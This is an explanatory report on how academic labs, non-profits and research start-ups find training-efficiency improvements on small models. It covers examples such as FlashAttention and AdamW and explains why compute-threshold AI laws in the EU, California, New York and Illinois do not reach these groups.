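# Tracking algorithmic efficiency advances by academic labs and research groups that train only small models

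## Algorithmic efficiency and the groups that study it on small models

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. The companies that build the largest models try to improve it. University labs, non-profit institutes and, more recently, a wave of research start-ups do too, and many of them test their ideas only on small models. Laws that impose duties above a set amount of training compute do not apply to groups that train only small models, although large developers use some of their findings.

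In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, rewrote the attention calculation. Attention is central to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with every other token, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores. Standard software wrote that table to the graphics chip's main memory and read it back several times. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the main memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, compared with roughly 19 for the small memory built into the processor, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data.

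The Stanford program cuts the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and rescales earlier results as new blocks come in, so the final answer is mathematically the same as before. The program never stores the full table, so when training needs the scores again, the chip recalculates them. This takes more arithmetic but less time than fetching them. For the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training GPT-2 from start to finish was up to three times as fast as with common software of the time.

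Dao and colleagues released their FlashAttention code publicly, and large developers adopted it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and lists FlashAttention among those in Llama 3. The method is now in its fourth version, which *AVO* (2026) counts among the state-of-the-art attention programs for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Company engineers are still refining it. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), two of them at Meta, report in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* 7.3 percent more throughput than the fourth version across 24 test cases, with a small loss in one of the four modes they timed.

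### Measuring an improvement

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six FLOP times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens of training text. Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens thus takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

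To compare two methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, a term that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits to Davidson and colleagues. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it a form that allows for different amounts of compute. Let A be the old method and B the new one. If B with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C, then f(C) is the gain of B over A at C:

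performance of B at C/f(C) = performance of A at C

Suppose method A reaches a certain loss with 10^20 FLOP. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If B's gain over A is 2 at that point, B reaches the same loss with half as much compute, 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A lab that switches to B and spends the full 10^20 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 2 × 10^20 FLOP under A, if the gain is still 2 at that scale. The research institute Epoch AI calls this figure effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the training compute actually spent. Some gains change with the amount of compute, so a single number for them holds only at the scale where it was measured.

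A gain also means little without a named older method and an agreed measure of performance. Even with both, the estimates can be imprecise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the gain of the transformer, the best-known innovation in the field, over the non-transformer designs in its dataset at 7.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the headline gains from a year of papers is therefore likely to overstate the year's progress.

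### Four kinds of improvement

Algorithmic progress takes several forms, and the formula works best for methods that reach the same loss with less compute. One example is AdamW, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text) that two researchers in Germany published in 2017. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it took 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP in total, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. Measuring the gain from such a method is straightforward in principle. Researchers train models with the old rule and the new one, plot loss against compute for each, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The gains tend to be modest, and most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models gained less than a factor of two.

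FlashAttention, by contrast, speeds up training on the same hardware. Its gain is slightly below 1 when C is counted in FLOP, because it does slightly more arithmetic to reach the same loss. The benefit appears only when C is counted in chip-hours or dollars. This omission is substantial, since Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, including most of the techniques for spreading one training run over many chips. Some of those took almost no FLOP to develop but a great deal of hardware to test. Such methods let a developer perform more FLOP on the same chips in the same time, but a count of FLOP per unit of performance shows no progress.

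Better data is harder to classify. Filtering web pages, changing the mix of sources or writing synthetic text can all let a model reach a given ability with less compute, and the formula allows the choice of data to count as part of the method. But the gains are hard to measure. Loss on a fixed sample of text may hardly change when new data improves a model's mathematics or programming, so researchers have to use test scores instead, and developers often keep the details of their data private. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates in the literature of up to 3 for data selection and 1.68 for tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, but judged both too uncertain to include in their totals. The estimates in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also cannot account for differences in training data between models. The effect of leaving data out could be large, since Epoch AI's essay on the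 subject argues that better data may explain most of what researchers have been calling algorithmic progress.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on capability without a new training method. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the original training compute. If 97 percent counts as a match, the formula gives a gain of about 33, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT was trained on BERT's outputs. Distillation is now routine. Nvidia built much of the synthetic training data for its Nemotron 3 Nano Omni from the outputs of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*. A surprisingly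 strong small model is therefore weak evidence that its makers found a better training method.

The remaining kind of improvement comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Test scores measure the result better than loss on ordinary text, which is a poor guide to it. The formula still applies to test scores in principle, but Epoch AI finds too little public information on how much compute developers use at this stage to estimate a trend.

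Efficiency gains in small models can be hard to measure, as with DR Tulu 2, a web research model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, announced on 1 December 2026. Ai2 made it by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3.5-4B, an existing model with 4 billion parameters. Its research abilities are comparable to those of models about a hundred times its size, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*. That comparison is of parameters, not training compute, and it leaves out whatever Qwen's developers spent on the starting model. Part of the saving was in web search fees, which had been about $5,000 per training run for the previous DR Tulu. Ai2 replaced the live searches with a simulated web of pages collected in advance.

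### The groups

Here, a small-scale research group means an academic lab, non-profit or company that develops training methods but trains only models far below the legal thresholds. Such groups supply a minority of the methods used in large models, though not a negligible one. In Barnett's table, 7 of the 36 innovations are credited to academic authors and the rest to industry. The true academic share may be somewhat higher, since developers tend to cite their own work (5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself). On the other hand, the count leaves out closed models such as those of OpenAI and Google, whose internal methods outsiders cannot list.

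University labs train models of very different sizes. Gundlach and most of the co-authors work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the transformers in their experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of those runs used around 10^18 FLOP. Marin, which began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, trains much larger models. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin trained a model with 8 billion parameters and then, in the summer of 2025, one with 32 billion, on Google's chips and with one person monitoring the run on most days. Marin has since released Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Going by the figures in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the largest is the model in the example above, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens.

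Barnett's figures imply that the frontier models of 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times as much as the top Delphi run. Marin's creator, the Stanford professor Percy Liang, may aim to go beyond Delphi's scale. He subtitled his conference talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026) "Open Development of Frontier AI".

Marin also publishes far more than a normal academic paper contains, including its code, its data and how the team prepared it, its experiments, settings and training logs (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). Ai2 is similarly open. Its OLMo 3 models of November 2025 have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 opened every training step, saved checkpoint and dataset to inspection, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. The main dataset holds about six trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training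 the larger model on all of it once would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the upper limit of what could still be called small-scale.

Efficiency claims can be hard to interpret even when a model is open. Ai2 says it trained the 7-billion-parameter version with 2.5 times the compute efficiency of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, measured in chip-hours per token. That figure reflects how fast the hardware processed the text, but a compute-equivalent gain would also have to account for how much the model learned from each token.

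Companies founded to find new training methods are the newest of these groups and the hardest to observe from outside. Investors call them neolabs, start-ups that put research before products, and Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that there are probably dozens. Not all of them work on efficiency; Reflection AI, for instance, wants to build an open-source model. Flapping Airplanes, which brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025, focuses on efficiency. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, without a product on sale, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

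Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and compute, and it is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Its longer-term aims include replacing gradient descent, the procedure by which nearly all current models learn, according to The Decoder. A competitor, Core Automation, is also pursuing designs that need far less training data. The only description of Flapping Airplanes' publishing habits comes from a thin source, NeuronFeed's company profile *Flapping Airplanes*, which describes it as "in stealth about its specific research directions". The company appears not to have published any training run large enough to compare with Marin's or Ai2's. Secrecy would fit its business plan, since Asher Spector told Bloomberg that it plans to eventually sell its technology to other AI firms. With a billion dollars in new funding, the company keeps its training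 runs small more by choice than necessity, and it could start larger ones without announcing them.

Some researchers have moved from open groups to closed ones. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford under Chris Ré, as his investor notes in GV's *Better Wings*. Ré co-authored FlashAttention. Spector took leave in September 2025 to run the company, and Mint describes neolabs drawing other promising students out of academia in the same way. Work that might once have appeared as a paper with free code may now stay inside a firm until the firm finds a buyer.

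## Why compute thresholds miss small-scale research

A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. In December 2026, the four such laws that matter most to AI developers in Europe and the United States are the European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. As long as its own models stay small, a university lab can publish a better training method, or a start-up can keep one secret, without having to report to anyone under these laws. There are three separate reasons for this: the training runs are too small to reach the thresholds, the rules apply to models and their developers rather than to methods, and some of the laws exempt research.

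### From a count of operations to a legal duty

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Lighter duties, such as those on copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for treating a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose.

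California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used the 10^26 figure, requiring developers to tell the federal government about training runs of that size and share their safety test results. The federal government revoked the order in January 2025.

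| Law | Training compute threshold | Exemption for research | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk; 10^23 as an indicative figure for general-purpose models | Models built only for research; research before a model reaches the market | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No general exemption | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Accredited New York universities doing academic research; the Empire AI consortium | January 2027 |
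| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | None | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

All four laws count total operations, which a developer can estimate before training or calculate afterwards from the number of chips and the hours they ran. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Because developers can predict the total, legal duties can begin before training ends. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it.

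The laws also have to define which training counts. New York and Illinois count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A recital to the EU Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Those shares date from 2024, and developers have since used reinforcement learning more heavily. Even then, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pretraining could raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A much better method could therefore add little to the compute count.

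The state definitions leave out the experiments a developer ran to learn how to train the model. A lab might make a thousand small test runs to develop one optimizer, but each run produces a separate model with its own small compute total.

Developers calculate their own training compute, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking the figures. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that few companies complied with an earlier New York AI rule that let them decide whether it applied to them. But even accurate counts would not tell the authorities about small-scale research groups, because the law does not apply to these groups and they do not have to report that they are exempt.

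The state laws set two tiers of duties. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly outside audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first in the country. In New York and Illinois, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to the upper tier, so a small company that crossed the compute threshold would have duties but would not face those fines.

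### How far small runs fall below the line

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many labs use for training, and eight of them fit in one server. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a typical training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

8 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At this rate the server would take about 3.6 days to perform 10^21 FLOP and about 99 years to perform 10^25. The table shows the times at the same speed for the legal thresholds and for examples from the previous section.

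| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | Largest run by Gundlach and colleagues, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 minutes |
| 1.8 × 10^19 | All experiments behind AdamW, as estimated by Barnett | 1.5 hours |
| 9 × 10^22 | Largest Delphi model | 11 months |
| 10^23 | EU indicative figure for general-purpose models | 1 year |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, one pass over its main dataset | 12 years |
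| 10^25 | EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 99 years |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | 990 years |

Among the larger open projects, Delphi's biggest run fell just short of the lower EU threshold, and Ai2's larger OLMo 3 model is well past it. Ai2 may therefore have some duties if it offers that model in Europe, although the EU Act relaxes the documentation rules for open-source models. The model's training compute is about an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold.

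Cost keeps most academic groups below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call optimistic. At that price, the 10^21 FLOP run costs about $1,250. They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. Few university labs could pay that, but the start-up Flapping Airplanes, which raised more than $1.1 billion in 2026, could pay for several such runs.

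To cover a training run of 10^21 FLOP, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold by a factor of 10,000. Anyone could then cross it by running one server for four days. Regulators would receive many reports about weak models and might still learn little about the methods behind them.

### Rules for models, not methods

FlashAttention, a faster method of calculating attention developed at Stanford, is an example of research that compute thresholds miss. The RAISE Act places duties on a person who trains a "frontier model", which in the act's narrow sense means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. FlashAttention is a piece of software, so it fails this definition regardless of how many operations are involved. Its inventors could publish it, sell it or keep it secret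 without becoming subject to the act. If a large developer uses it in a run above the threshold, the duties fall on that developer and concern the finished model.

Even developers covered by the New York and Illinois laws do not have to disclose which training methods they used or where those methods came from. Their transparency reports cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details, and larger companies add summaries of their risk assessments. The EU AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to describe the training process in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Officials could learn from this documentation that a large developer had adopted a small lab's method, but only after the model had been built, and they would not learn about methods that no large developer had adopted.

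Some new methods also reduce the training compute on which the thresholds are based. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a small lab finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 that holds at this scale. A developer can then match the model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls outside all three state laws. As such gains accumulate, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with a given level of ability. FlashAttention does not have this effect, because it makes training faster and cheaper without reducing the FLOP used.

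An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, posted on the State Senate website, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, however little compute their own training used. The final act leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Even the earlier version would not have covered a lab that found a better optimizer and tested it only on small models trained from scratch.

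### Exemptions for universities and research

The RAISE Act exempts New York's accredited universities and colleges, but only "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models. A New York university that sold access to a very large model might therefore lose its exemption for that activity. The act also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports, whatever type of work it does. Universities in other states, non-profits such as Ai2, and start-ups get no exemption.

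California's law has "no broad explicit university exemption", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Illinois act has none either, but its definition of a "person" lists private individuals and businesses and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A public university is arguably a governmental body, so the act might cover a private university in Chicago but not the University of Illinois. The act has not yet taken effect, so no court has tested this reading.

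The EU Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and it generally does not regulate research on a model before the model reaches the market. The exclusion depends on purpose, so companies can rely on it as well as universities. Publishing a paper about a method does not put a model on the market, but releasing a trained model for anyone to download may well do so. Open groups such as Marin and Ai2 could therefore have a weaker claim to the exclusion than a firm that releases nothing.

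These exemptions make little difference now because the groups are so far below the main thresholds. They would matter more if lawmakers lowered the thresholds. If New York's were 10^22 operations, for example, a university in the state could still train a model the size of Delphi's largest for academic research without reporting it, but Ai2 would come under the act if it offered a similar model there.

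### Other routes to a smaller model

The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria listed by Bommasani and colleagues include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can qualify as having a high impact on the market. A panel of scientific advisers can also alert the Commission to a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria.

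If a research group used a new method to train an unusually capable model with 10^23 FLOP, strong test results could lead the panel to issue an alert and the Commission to designate the model. But the group could instead publish the method after testing it only on weak models, which would leave no model to designate. Parameters, energy use and customers are all properties of a model or its market. Some of the evidence also comes late, since test results require a trained model and user numbers require a released one. The panel could act on the first powerful model that used the method, but only after the scale-up, when a developer first uses a method from small models in a large run.

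Lawmakers can also revise the thresholds. The EU Act lets the Commission change its figure, but has no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, which would put it even further above the compute that small groups use. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Starting in 2028, an office in that department must report each year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law. Illinois requires similar reports starting in 2029.

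The New York report must also cover developments relevant to the purposes of the act, so the office could use it to describe an important efficiency method from a small lab. But the office would have to find the method itself, because the lab has no duty to send it anything. Illinois encourages developers to report safety incidents with models below the threshold, but only if they also have a model above it. These incidents involve harm from a model or loss of control over one, so a successful efficiency experiment would not count.

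### The case for leaving small groups out

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually means greater ability, and greater ability can mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute a very crude measure of risk. But developers can calculate it easily before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model or its data. A regulator can use compute to pick out a few models for closer study, then decide from test results which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler compare this to American environmental rules, under which officials fully assess the risk only after a pollutant's concentration crosses a set level.

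Compute thresholds exclude small groups by design. Compute costs money, so a high threshold applies to the organizations best able to pay for compliance and spares start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers. Belfield (2024) similarly argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, each once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. A graduate student, by contrast, might make hundreds of short runs without any legal staff to classify them.

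If dangerous abilities appear only in very large models, the argument also covers methods. An efficient optimizer tested on a tiny model then does no harm by itself, and if a large developer later uses it in a run above 10^26 operations, the state laws apply to that run, where the danger arises. Monitoring the optimizer's inventors would burden them and add little safety. But this depends on dangerous models staying above the threshold, and compute-saving methods may allow developers to build them below it. Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his proposals.

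Heim and Koessler respond that such improvements are gradual and are not a way of evading the law. A developer who cuts training compute without changing the method gets a weaker model. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will train slightly smaller models to escape regulation. It is less convincing for groups whose purpose is to change the method, and they assume that no single discovery will bring a large gain at once.

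Updating the threshold is hard because efficiency gains create reasons both to lower it and to raise it. If a given ability takes less compute, a regulator may want to lower the threshold to keep covering it. But cheaper training also lets more and smaller organizations cross any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

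One alternative is a threshold in effective compute, which would account for better methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. The regulator would also need to know how much compute each new method saves, including methods that companies keep secret, so this threshold would increase the need to track efficiency research.

### Critics of compute as a measure

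Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The relationship between compute and ability is changing quickly, and researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. The laws gave no clear reason for setting thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Their rules for counting FLOP were vague enough to leave loopholes, and the count ignores extra compute that a model uses while answering a question.

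Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon with 180 billion. These examples show that size is a poor guide to ability across generations of models, but they are weaker evidence about training compute, because a small model trained on enough text can still use a great deal of compute.

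Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set share of the newest models, together with an index that combines several measures of performance. The threshold would still exclude the tiny models on which many labs test their ideas. The index might identify an unusually strong small model, but it would not score a new optimizer.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker mainly about whether compute is good enough for a first filter. They think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for, since a first filter does not have to measure risk precisely. But they agree that compute is a crude guide, and they too want regulators to look at capabilities before deciding on safeguards.

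California's advisers took a position between the two. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, which would have used a $100 million training cost as its trigger. Percy Liang, the creator of Marin, was one of the senior advisers. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. Their reasons include that efficiency is improving quickly, that distillation and synthetic data are hard to account for, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. They see more promise in thresholds based on risk tests and real-world impact, though these also have practical problems. Such thresholds might bring a capable small model under the law, but they too apply only when there is a model to test or use.

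### Revenue and research spending as triggers

Lawmakers could also decide whom to regulate by the size of the organization. The three state laws already do this in part with their $500 million revenue test, but the test only adds duties for some developers above the compute threshold and doesn't cover any below it.

A revenue test alone would produce odd results. Flapping Airplanes, which has nothing on sale, would probably fall below $500 million despite its high valuation. Large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, so a law that counted all of this income would cover them however little computing hardware their AI labs had. Bommasani and colleagues similarly consider tests based on general company size "generally undesirable" for AI, because they can miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and catch large firms in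 other industries that are only trying out AI.

A research spending threshold would identify well-funded start-ups better than a compute threshold. A law could, for example, cover any organization that spends more than $100 million a year on AI research. Flapping Airplanes could easily cross that line if it spends its new funding quickly. The law's duties would apply whether or not an organization had trained a large model, so a legislature could attach them to the research itself. A spending threshold would also be a natural starting point for proposals to limit such research.

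Spending is hard to check, however. Private companies do not usually publish their accounts, and a firm has some freedom in deciding what to call research. When equipment is shared, a regulator would also have to decide whose spending to count. Marin, for example, trained on Google's chips. Spending figures may not be final until after the end of the year, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins.

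A $100 million spending threshold would still miss most university groups, because good ideas can be very cheap to test. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100, and at the speed in the calculation above, the experiments behind AdamW would cost little more than $20 in chip time. Salaries would add much more, but even a well-staffed lab would spend far less than $100 million. A threshold low enough to include such a lab would also cover many companies that use AI but have never invented a training method.

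## What it takes to find an algorithmic improvement

Finding an algorithmic improvement has often taken little compute. Half of the 36 methods that Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from papers whose experiments used less than 10^21 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s can perform in about four days. Finding an improvement also takes skilled labor, much of it spent on ideas that fail, and AI agents are starting to do some of that work.

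### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett took a list of methods from the developers' reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they built on (two Llamas and DeepSeek-V2). For each pretraining method, Barnett estimated the total training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also estimated the hardware capacity, the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second).

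Developing the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the models its inventors trained only to test single components. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and a total capacity of 85 TFLOP/s, compared with about 1,000 TFLOP/s for a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could test them with a few training steps.

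Barnett then found that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. This overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap could design experiments that need less compute or run their chips for longer. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining them with other measures, such as legal frameworks. Barnett also thinks some loss of speed would probably be worth the added safety.

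The hardware result rests on fewer cases, because only 23 rows in the paper's appendix table give a hardware figure. Of those, 14 are at or below 8,000 TFLOP/s, roughly the capacity of eight H100s. Eight of the nine methods above that level are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, and most of them spread one training run over many chips. A hardware cap would therefore mainly have blocked methods for using large clusters.

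Six of the seven innovations that the table labels academic used less than 10^21 FLOP or a negligible amount, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry. The times below assume eight H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Academic innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization (2014) | Gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs | Negligible | 4.5 | Negligible |
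| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 47 minutes |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts a model's parameters | 1.76 × 10^19 | 329 | 1.5 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.37 × 10^20 | 149 | 12 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.22 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 2 days |
| Context parallelism (2023) | Splits long texts over many chips | 9.65 × 10^20 | 400,000 | 3.5 days |
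| Annealing on high-quality data (2024) | Finishes training on better text | 1.25 × 10^23 | Not given | 15 months |

Context parallelism took few operations to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware equal to about 400 H100s. The method only helps when many chips work on the same text, so a small lab could not have run the experiment, even though it could have performed that many operations. Annealing is the one academic entry above 10^21 FLOP, presumably because the value of better data is hard to show without training fairly large models.

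### Rising costs and missing experiments

The innovations that used little compute are mostly older ones. None of the eight entries dated 2024 used less than 10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22. Excluding cases that used negligible compute, Barnett estimates that the FLOP used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

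If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will be 10^6 TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. At Heim and Koessler's rental price for an H100, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.25 million, which few university groups could pay for one project.

But the trend describes how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. At least six of the eight entries from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which developed the two models. A company with a large cluster has little reason to look for the smallest experiment that would answer a question. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of improvement.

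Other gaps in the data make the totals too low. The estimates cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and early exploration. They also omit the earlier research that each innovation built on and most of the later work to validate it at scale. A result on small models may not hold on large ones, and testing whether it does can take much more resources than the original experiments.

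The sample also leaves out closed models, whose internal innovations may have needed either more or less compute. It excludes post-training, where Barnett thinks experiments may have needed less compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of how much compute failed attempts use. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as fast as they can, using eight H100s. In April, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Those records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the first introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A run of 1.43 minutes takes about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP at the speed assumed above, so a contestant could make about 3,600 of them before reaching 10^21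 FLOP.

In July, METR (2026) published interviews with two contestants who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Contestants commonly worked on a single H100 or an online notebook and moved to a full server for the final tests. The two interviewees spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, including about 20 hours of tinkering before one record showed any promise.

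METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. All 82 records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. These figures are rough because they come from the contestants' memories of six records and AI-generated guesses about the rest. They also leave out most of the research behind borrowed ideas. An original change took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent improvement as a copied one.

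The contest suggests that the main loss from a failed idea on a very small model is people's time. This may not be true of larger models, where every failed idea also uses expensive chip time.

### The chips that university groups have

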